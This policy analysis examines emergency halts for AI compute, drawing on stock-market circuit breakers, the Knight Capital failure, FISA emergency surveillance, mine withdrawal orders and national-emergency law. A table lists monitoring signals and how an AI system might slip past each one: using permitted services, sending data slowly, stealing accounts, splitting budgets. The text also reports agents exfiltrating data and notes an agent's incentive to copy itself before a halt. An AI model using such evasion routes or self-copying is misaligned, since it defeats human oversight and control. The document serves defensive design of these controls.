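expected cost = cost of having the switch + sum over attacks of probability × (time to contain × damage rate + disruption from the halt)

The first term covers the loss of trust that a switch causes even if nobody uses it. In the formula, damage accumulates at a steady rate, which would badly understate the danger of an agent that copies itself. The disruption from a halt is also a fixed amount, however long the halt lasts, so automatic expiry does nothing to reduce it. In practice, a longer halt of AI compute usually causes more disruption.

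## Trading halts on stock exchanges

Even a well-practiced pause committee needs time to agree. Stock exchanges avoid this delay with circuit breakers, which are automatic trading halts governed by rules that regulators approve in advance. Each rule sets a measurement and a threshold. When the measurement crosses the threshold, computers halt trading without waiting for anyone's approval, and trading usually resumes after a fixed time.

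### How the US rules work

The market-wide circuit breaker follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, lists three thresholds, all measured from the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
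| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the first two levels can trigger a halt only once a day. After a halt at 7 percent, trading resumes and stops again only if the fall reaches 13 percent, so nobody can keep the market shut with a string of short halts.

Individual stocks have a separate circuit breaker. A computer averages the stock's price over the past five minutes and sets a band around that average, normally 5 percent either way for a large company. If the average is $100, nobody can trade the stock below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Together, the two systems block extreme trades first, then pause one stock, and stop the whole market only in a general crash.

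The 15-second delay filters out brief disturbances. An earlier version of the rule, introduced after a sudden crash in May 2010, paused a stock whenever its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Mistaken trades set off some of those pauses (Moise, 2023, *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*). The current version responds to quoted prices instead of completed trades.

Thresholds also need updating. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges with advisers from trading firms, explains that the original 1988 rule halted trading when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index, fell by a fixed number of points. As the Dow rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. In October 1997 the first market-wide halt came after a fall of only 4.54 percent, and a second halt that afternoon closed the market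 for the day. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent. These were too high to halt trading during a 9 percent plunge in May 2010, and the exchanges later adopted the present levels. A trigger for AI based on a fixed amount of computing would probably go out of date much faster.

### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in ten days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Each time, the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent.

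| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped on time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The slowest step was at CME, a futures exchange, where staff stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement on a conference call that was already open. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts.

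The benefit of the halts is harder to establish. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they calmed the market without causing harm, although its members were judging a system that they ran or traded on. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the exchanges' trade association, also found lower trading costs and less selling pressure after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more and trading cost more immediately after the market reopened, but that investors bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. It concluded that the overall effect was stabilizing.

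Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices neared the threshold and thinks the market would probably have been fine without a halt. Nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without the halts, and markets often calm down after a sharp fall anyway. The episode is therefore much better evidence that automatic halts can start and end reliably than that they help.

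Moise examined 2,850 single-stock pauses from January to April 2020, counting each stock once a day. In more than three-quarters of them, the price moved back after the pause, which suggests a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers rather than important news. Trading costs also rose after pauses. Spatt (2023), a former SEC chief economist who responded to Moise's work, wondered whether such pauses help at all and warned that regulators had designed the rules from very few extreme events; AI regulators would start with even fewer.

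### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016. A 5 percent move in its main index, up or down, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move would close the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day, the index fell 5 percent by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27, and the market closed at 1:33. On January 7, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., and the market closed at 9:58, about a minute after it reopened. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank, the regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying it had amplified volatility.

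The usual explanation is the "magnet effect". Investors who fear that a halt will trap them sell before it comes, and their selling pushes the price down to the threshold. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, tested this with second-by-second data on Chinese index futures. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold. In a comparison period without circuit breakers, the distance to the threshold made no significant difference, even though the index once fell far enough to have caused a halt. Demand to trade also surged near the threshold, but the supply of offers did not.

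The same study found that neither the probability of a further price fall nor ordinary volatility increased as the threshold approached, which is evidence against the simplest version of the theory. The effect appeared only in the jumps. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) also points to another reason to sell. A ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and some analysts expected them to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares. Jian and colleagues say that no major economic news explains the falls, but four trading days are too few to separate the effect of the new rule from the effect of fear about those sales. The magnet effect probably made the falls worse, but by an unknown amount.

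The American evidence is also divided. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which fear of a halt makes prices more volatile near the threshold, and found the same pattern in US futures data. But *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts. The MWCB Working Group adds that prices kept falling after each halt but did not reach the next threshold, 13 percent, which they might have reached if it had been pulling them down.

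China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt investors had good reason to expect a second that would keep them from selling until the next day. Chen recommends setting thresholds wider where prices normally move more. South Korea shows how much this matters. Its first threshold is a fall of 8 percent that lasts more than a minute, Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports. That test is harder to meet than the American one, yet the main index triggered a halt for the eighth time that year on July 29, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

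### Knight Capital's missing switch

On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because nobody stopped its faulty trading software for about 45 minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker could not help, because the fault affected 154 stocks rather than the whole index. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong inside the company.

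Knight's software split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders switched that function on. After retiring the function, Knight had moved the counter that used to stop it once a customer order was complete, so the server kept sending smaller orders. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

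Staff had several chances to notice:

- **From 8:01 a.m.:** Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- **At the opening:** Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
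- **During the 45 minutes:** Technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to those as well.

The failure was partly one of authority, since Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. But faster approval would not have been enough. If the losses built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $150 million in the 15 minutes that approval by three of seven signers takes on average in the earlier model. Knight accumulated positions of about $6.65 billion, or $2.5 million a second, so a working $2 million limit on that account might have stopped the orders within about a second.

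An SEC rule already required such a control. Brokers had to automatically block orders that exceeded a preset amount of capital, and to block erroneous or duplicate orders. They also had to review these controls every year, and their chief executives had to certify them. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the software that failed. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under this rule.

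### What a trigger for AI compute would measure

A stock index suits an automatic trigger because it updates every second and anyone can check it. Faking a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 would also be very expensive. But there is no agreed measure for loss of control over an AI system, and the evidence for it may exist only in one company's logs.

Even in markets, the easiest quantity to measure may not be the right trigger for a halt. Chen thinks a trigger based only on price is probably a bad idea, and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorder. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that a trigger based on volatility would weaken the magnet effect.

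Knight's case suggests starting with something much narrower than loss of control. According to the SEC, Knight could have compared the orders leaving its software with those entering it. A computer can notice that 212 orders have become millions without knowing why. Some AI signals would be equally simple, but each has weaknesses:

| Signal | How a system might avoid it | How someone might set it off |
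|---|---|---|
| Any internet connection from a sealed test environment | Go through a service that the test is allowed to use | Open a connection on purpose |
| More than a set amount of data leaving each hour | Send less at a time, or use several routes | Start a large backup |
| A new administrator account that no employee requested | Steal an existing account | Create one with a stolen password |
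| Computing costs above an approved budget | Open several accounts, each below the limit | Run up costs on a customer's account |

A known limit can be useful even if a system stays below it. Suppose a trigger fires when more than 10 gigabytes leave a site in an hour. A one-terabyte model would need 100 hours to leave without setting off the trigger, compared with about 13 minutes at full speed over a fast connection. The limit works only if it covers every route out of the site. A simple check for forbidden connections might have missed the messages in OpenAI's July incident, because the agents exchanged them through a permitted software service.

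An AI system could also produce a magnet effect, because an agent that knows a halt is close has a reason to copy itself immediately. Keeping the exact threshold secret would make a halt harder to anticipate, but it would also make it harder for a company to show that a halt was unjustified. The operator could give the threshold to an auditor in advance, so that the auditor can check afterward whether the halt was consistent with it.

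Requiring two instruments to agree makes deliberate false alarms harder without adding time for approval, but it also causes more missed emergencies. If an attacker has a 2 percent chance of fooling each instrument, and the chances are independent, the chance of fooling both is 1 in 2,500. If each instrument independently detects 90 percent of real events, both detect only 81 percent. As with human signers, the protection against false alarms disappears if both instruments rely on the same falsified data.

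### Short automatic halts that people can extend

Automatic triggers are most attractive when harm grows quickly. If the harm doubles every 10 minutes, waiting for three of seven signers multiplies it by 3.7 on average. An automatic trigger that waits for the signal to last one minute, as South Korea's does, lets the harm grow by only 7 percent.

As in the earlier two-stage rule, people then decide whether to extend the halt, so it must last long enough for them to respond. In the seven-signer model, 43 percent of 15-minute halts would expire before three signers could extend them. Fewer than one in a thousand one-hour halts would expire that way.

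Short halts also make false alarms less disruptive. If a data center has one false alarm a month, hour-long halts take up 12 hours a year, or 0.14 percent of its running time, while three-day halts take up 36 days. This assumes that the alarms come separately. A faulty software update could trigger a halt at every site at once, so when many alarms arrive together, the rule might only throttle the computers and leave the decision to halt them fully to people. But this precaution would slow the response to a real emergency that spread everywhere.

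Sealed test environments are probably the best place to start using automatic halts. A rule that stopped a test as soon as anything in it reached the internet would have taken effect on July 8, more than three days before OpenAI's agents took data from Hugging Face, if the network equipment had recognized the connection. A false alarm in a test environment would only delay research, so the test could stay off until staff approve a restart. A model that hospitals depend on should restart automatically unless people extend the halt.

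## Emergency legal powers that are reviewed afterward

Most trading halts end within minutes, too soon for anyone to appeal. A shutdown of AI compute could last for days or weeks, so somebody has to be able to overturn it. The US government already has powers that let an official act first and justify the action later. Here is how three of them work:

| | Emergency surveillance | Mine withdrawal order | National emergency |
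|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Attorney General | One federal inspector | President |
| Trigger | No time to get a court order that the facts would justify | Imminent danger in a mine | The President's own finding |
| When it ends | Within 7 days, unless a judge approves | When an inspector finds that the danger is over | After a year, unless the President renews it |
| Who reviews it | A judge | An independent commission, then the courts | Congress, or a court if somebody sues |

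### Seven days to convince a judge

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, the government normally needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected foreign agent in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the section on these orders, makes an exception for emergencies:

1. The Attorney General finds that the surveillance can't wait for an order and that the facts would justify one.
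2. The Attorney General, or someone acting for them, tells a judge of the court at the time of the decision.
3. The government applies for an order as soon as practicable, and within seven days at most.
4. The surveillance ends when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses, or after seven days, whichever comes first.

If no judge approves the surveillance, the government can't use the results as evidence in any court or official proceeding. It also can't otherwise use or disclose what it learned about Americans without their consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. An official who starts surveillance without a judge's approval and without good reason therefore risks losing much of its benefit.

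Longer surveillance also needs higher authority. When a foreigner under lawful surveillance abroad turns out to have entered the United States, the head of an intelligence agency can continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours if a gap in coverage would endanger lives. The Attorney General can then authorize up to seven days, and only a judge can approve the months of surveillance after that. This resembles the two-stage rule in the earlier model, except that the later approvals come from people outside the first official's agency.

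The law also bars lawsuits against communications providers, landlords and custodians for assisting in response to a court order or an emergency request under the act. The data center operator in the power-cut hypothetical hesitated because a customer might sue it, and a similar protection could remove that reason for delay.

The review has weaknesses, though. The judge hears only the government's side, and most targets never learn about the surveillance. The government's own Attorney General checks whether it has obeyed the limits on using the information. Investigators also still know what they heard, even if the court later rejects the surveillance.

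The time limit has also grown. Congress originally allowed 24 hours, then extended this to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate in 2003 that the government had made more than 170 emergency authorizations in 2002, over three times as many as in the previous 23 years combined. The September 2001 attacks explain much of that increase, but the increase also suggests that officials will use an emergency procedure heavily once they have a reason to. There is little public information on how often judges later refused to approve these authorizations.

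### Mine inspectors and imminent danger

A federal mine inspector can order people out of a mine without getting approval first. Under the mine safety chapter of the U.S. Code, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must determine which part of the mine it affects and order out everyone except the people needed to fix it. The law defines imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before it can be fixed.

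The order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger is over, unless the Secretary of Labor, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission or a court lifts it sooner. The inspector must sign a written order that describes the danger and the area in detail. A mine operator who objects has 30 days to apply to the commission, which is independent of the inspectors. The commission must offer a hearing promptly, but neither it nor a court may suspend the order in the meantime.

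A slower procedure applies to conditions that could become an imminent danger and that existing technology can't fix. The inspector issues a notice, the department investigates, and the operator can ask for a public hearing before the Secretary decides whether to clear the area. California's recommendations for AI similarly distinguish imminent threats from lesser problems.

The miners' representatives can also challenge a decision to lift an order and ask the commission to reinstate it. The review therefore covers orders that were wrongly issued or wrongly lifted. The AI proposals give a right of appeal only to the company, though others might have good reason to contest an early restart, such as a hospital that an AI agent had attacked.

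Reviewers usually defer to the inspector. In *Old Ben Coal* (1975), a federal appeals court held that an inspector's finding should stand unless the inspector had abused their discretion. This makes sense because an inspector who waits for certainty may act too late to protect miners from a roof collapse. But it also means an operator can lose even if the danger was debatable.

The power suits mines better than it would suit AI. An inspector has been inside the mine, the order covers a known area, and the operator can usually end it by repairing the fault. An official who halts an AI system may be relying on someone else's logs, and the company may have no way to show that the system is now safe. A cabinet secretary also has more political reasons to shut down an AI company than an inspector has to close a coal mine.

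### National emergencies that last for decades

In 1973, a Senate committee found that four outdated national emergencies were still in effect, including one from the 1933 banking crisis. As the journalist Becky Little recounts, this led Congress to pass the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and made future ones temporary. The act does not define *emergency*. A separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), allows sanctions and other economic measures once the President declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.

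Under the U.S. Code, a national emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before that date, the President publishes a notice of renewal and sends it to Congress. The President doesn't need anyone else's agreement to renew it. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), issued on November 3, extended the oldest emergency for another year in about 200 words. President Carter declared that emergency on November 14, 1979, during the hostage crisis, so it has now lasted 47 years.

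About 48 emergencies are in force, going by the title of The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists what became of each declaration as of June 24, 2026. Here are the first 33, which run from 1979 to the days after the September 2001 attacks:

| What happened | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| A President ended it by order | 22 |
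| Presidents have kept renewing it | 9 |
| It expired because nobody renewed it | 1 |
| No record of renewal or termination | 1 |

Only one of these emergencies definitely ended because it expired, and by then the President had already declared a replacement that protected the same Russian assets. The act does seem to make Presidents reconsider, since they ended 22 emergencies themselves, but they also replaced some of those. Presidents declared six separate emergencies to keep export controls in force when the law behind them lapsed.

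Even a missed renewal deadline may not end an emergency. A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, but the President then continued it as if it had never lapsed. Unlike a blockchain pause, which ends automatically on its stored date, a legal deadline needs somebody to enforce it.

Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses, without the President's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't use such votes to overrule the executive, and in 1985 Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Ending an emergency against the President's will therefore takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019, Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181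 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds.

The U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* records that Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by law in April 2023. President Biden signed that law, so Congress did not have to override a veto. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that on the government's reading of IEEPA, a veto-proof majority in Congress would be the only restraint on the President's emergency tariffs. Two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

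### How long the tariff case took

Those tariffs gave the courts a very large use of emergency power to review. In early 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to tax imports from almost every country. Two makers of educational toys sued in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Businesses and states brought a second case in the Court of International Trade, which handles customs disputes.

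| Date | Event | Days since the toy makers sued |
|---|---|---|
| April 22, 2025 | The toy makers sue | 0 |
| May 29, 2025 | A district court rules in their favor | 37 |
| June 20, 2025 | The Supreme Court refuses to speed up their appeal | 59 |
| September 9, 2025 | It agrees to hear both cases | 140 |
| November 5, 2025 | It hears arguments | 197 |
| February 20, 2026 | It rules that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs | 304 |
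| About May 11, 2026 | Importers receive the first refunds | 384 |

The first ruling came fairly quickly, but the courts let the government keep collecting the tariffs while it appealed. If importers paid at a steady rate from February 2025, about 70 percent of the money came in after the May ruling. The Supreme Court agreed with the toy makers about the tariffs but threw out their judgment because they should have sued in the Court of International Trade, the only court that could hear such a case. An emergency law can prevent disputes over where to sue by naming one court, as the AI Kill Switch Act does.

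The case took much longer than many compute halts would last. When the government cut off access to Fable 5, the model was available again after 18 days, less than half the time the toy makers waited for their first ruling. A company in that position might win its case, but too late to shorten the halt.

### What the refunds could repair

Money is relatively easy to give back, especially when customs records show who paid it. By July 31, the government had repaid about $100 billion, including interest, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). Rogelberg's *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds* (2026) reports that the total passed $115 billion in August, compared with $166 billion collected from over 330,000 importers.

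Many importers were still waiting for refunds in November. Some had made technical errors in their claims or lacked the right paperwork, and others had imported through another company that was the official importer. Shoppers who paid higher prices have no direct claim to the money and depend on companies to pass it on. Refunds also can't bring back customers that a business lost while it was short of cash.

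The government disputes who should be paid. Judge Richard Eaton of the Court of International Trade ordered a refund system for all importers in March, and it opened on April 20. *As US Customs refines its tariff refund system* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Justice Department believes only companies involved in the more than 2,500 lawsuits are entitled to refunds. Eaton certified a class action on October 8 that could cover everyone else, and the government has until December 9 to respond to the request for a refund order. *Why Importers Should Assess IEEPA Refund Claims Now* (Finkelstein) warns that companies that wait may miss the deadline to sue.

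After losing the case, the President announced new tariffs under other laws, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates the President’s IEEPA Tariffs*. Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told* reports that the Court of International Trade ruled against temporary tariffs imposed under a law on balance-of-payments deficits, and that the case went to appeal. That law limits such tariffs to 15 percent and 150 days. The toy makers waited about twice that long for a final ruling, so here an expiry date offers protection sooner than a court ruling does.

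The Supreme Court's decision doesn't settle how far a President could use IEEPA against AI. It left open the limits of the power to "regulate" imports, and the law still lets a President block transactions in property that foreigners have an interest in. A President might try to use that blocking power on a foreign company's AI chips or cloud accounts.

### Ackerman's escalating majorities

*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman, proposes emergency powers that become harder to renew each time. After a major terrorist attack, the President could act alone for a week or two, until Congress had time to meet. The emergency would then end unless Congress voted to continue it, and each vote would need a larger majority than the last, up to 80 percent.

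| Period | Approval needed | House votes, if all 435 members vote | Members who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | President alone | None | None |
| Next two months | Majority | 218 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 261 | 175 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 305 | 131 |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 348 | 88 |

Under the National Emergencies Act, 146 House members can keep an emergency going by voting against overriding the president's veto. Ackerman's plan would require 80 percent of each house to vote to extend an emergency after about six months, so 88 House members could end one. The 1979 Iran emergency would by now have had to pass nearly 280 such votes in each house.

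Ackerman drew on South Africa's constitution. Under it, a declared emergency lasts 21 days, the first extension needs a majority in parliament, and later extensions need 60 percent. He also wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and he wanted the government to compensate people it had wrongly detained.

Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), doubted that a special emergency regime could be kept separate from ordinary law. Terrorism has no clear end, and powers that people get used to in an emergency may affect what they accept afterward. Ackerman answered that governments will take extraordinary measures after an attack anyway, so it is safer to give those measures a fixed end than to let courts stretch the ordinary rules to permit them.

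David Cole, in *The Priority of Morality* (2004), objected mainly to the powers themselves, which would let the government detain people for weeks without the usual evidence. He doubted that voting would protect a minority whose freedom the majority was giving up for its own safety. Higher voting thresholds help only if some legislators are willing to defend that minority. AI companies have lobbyists and many customers, so this is less of a problem for them than for immigrants suspected of terrorism.

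An 80 percent threshold also might not block emergency powers while people are afraid. Six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, the House passed the Patriot Act by 357 to 66, or 84 percent. But Ackerman's highest threshold applies only after six months, when some of the fear may have passed. In December 2005, the House approved a renewal of the Patriot Act by 251 to 174, or 59 percent, which would have fallen short of even the 60 percent threshold. The two bills were different, so the comparison is rough.

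A small group could also end emergency powers while the threat was still real, or demand favors in return for its votes. Ackerman accepted that risk because Congress could still deal with a lasting threat through ordinary legislation, and because a President who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to consult it early. This is reasonable if Congress has time to pass a law, but an AI system that restarts after a failed vote may not leave enough time.

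In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue more generally that laws like the National Emergencies Act have done little to restrain Presidents, and that public opinion and politics restrain them more. Ackerman's plan avoids the act's main weakness, because under it an emergency ends if Congress does nothing. But an official can choose a different power with weaker limits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Africa's government used a disaster law instead of declaring a state of emergency. The law let a minister extend the pandemic measures one month at a time, and they lasted about two years.

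### Making renewal harder for AI compute

An expiry date restrains an official only if renewing the power is harder than using it the first time. FISA meets this condition because an independent judge has to agree within a week, but the National Emergencies Act does not, because the same person makes both decisions and renewal takes only a short notice. If a Secretary could renew a halt on AI compute with another signature, the expiry date would not restrain the Secretary.

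The seven-signer model can be used to estimate roughly what rising thresholds would do. Suppose that false evidence has persuaded everyone to begin a halt, and that each signer has a 20 percent chance of noticing the deception at each renewal. Suppose also that in a real emergency each signer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly voting against renewal. In both cases, assume that all seven vote in time and judge independently.

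| Votes needed to renew (of 7) | Wrongful halt continues | Real halt continues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 85% | 97% |
| 6 | 58% | 85% |
| 7 | 21% | 48% |

Ackerman's percentages translate to four, five, five and six of the seven signers. If every signer judges afresh at each vote, a wrongful halt stays in force through all four votes 40 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent if a simple majority is always enough. But a justified halt stays in force only 80 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent, so a dangerous system restarts in one emergency out of five.

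Ackerman's plan would therefore be too risky in a loss-of-control emergency if a failed vote to extend the halt restarted the system at full power. A law could require a restricted restart and allow a new halt on new evidence of danger, with a judge checking that the evidence is new. Without that check, an official could avoid the higher voting thresholds by ordering a new halt.

The periods would also have to be shorter. Two months offline could ruin an AI company, so the votes might come after a day, three days and a week. Signers voting this often would need new information each time, or they would probably repeat their last decision.

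### Making review count

Review restrains an official only if it is quick and independent and has consequences. In the tariff case, the review was independent and had a large consequence, but the government collected the tariffs for months before the final ruling. Mine operators can get an independent hearing promptly, but the order they are challenging stays in force until the decision. FISA's review meets all three conditions to some extent, although it takes place in secret and the judge hears only one side.

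For compute, the deadline should apply to the reviewer as well as the company. A law could require a judge to rule within seven days of a halt, with the burden of proof on the government. It could also provide for technical experts, appointed in advance, to help the judge understand the logs. Some evidence might have to stay secret, but a lawyer with a security clearance could still argue the company's side.

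Choosing the right consequence for a wrongful compute halt is harder. Under FISA, officials who act without a good reason can lose what they gained. But a wrongful halt benefits the official by harming the target, and turning the chips back on doesn't undo that harm. The government could instead pay compensation at a rate set in advance, so that companies don't have to sue over each claim. At $2 per chip-hour, for example, a 30-day halt of 10,000 chips would cost the government $14.4 million, which might cover the rent on the chips but not the loss of customers.

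Taxpayers would bear that cost, so it might not deter the official. A stronger consequence would be to require a second signature on the official's halt orders for six months after a judge finds that one had no reasonable basis. An honest mistake based on good evidence shouldn't trigger this requirement, because an official who fears punishment for every false alarm will act too late in a real emergency.
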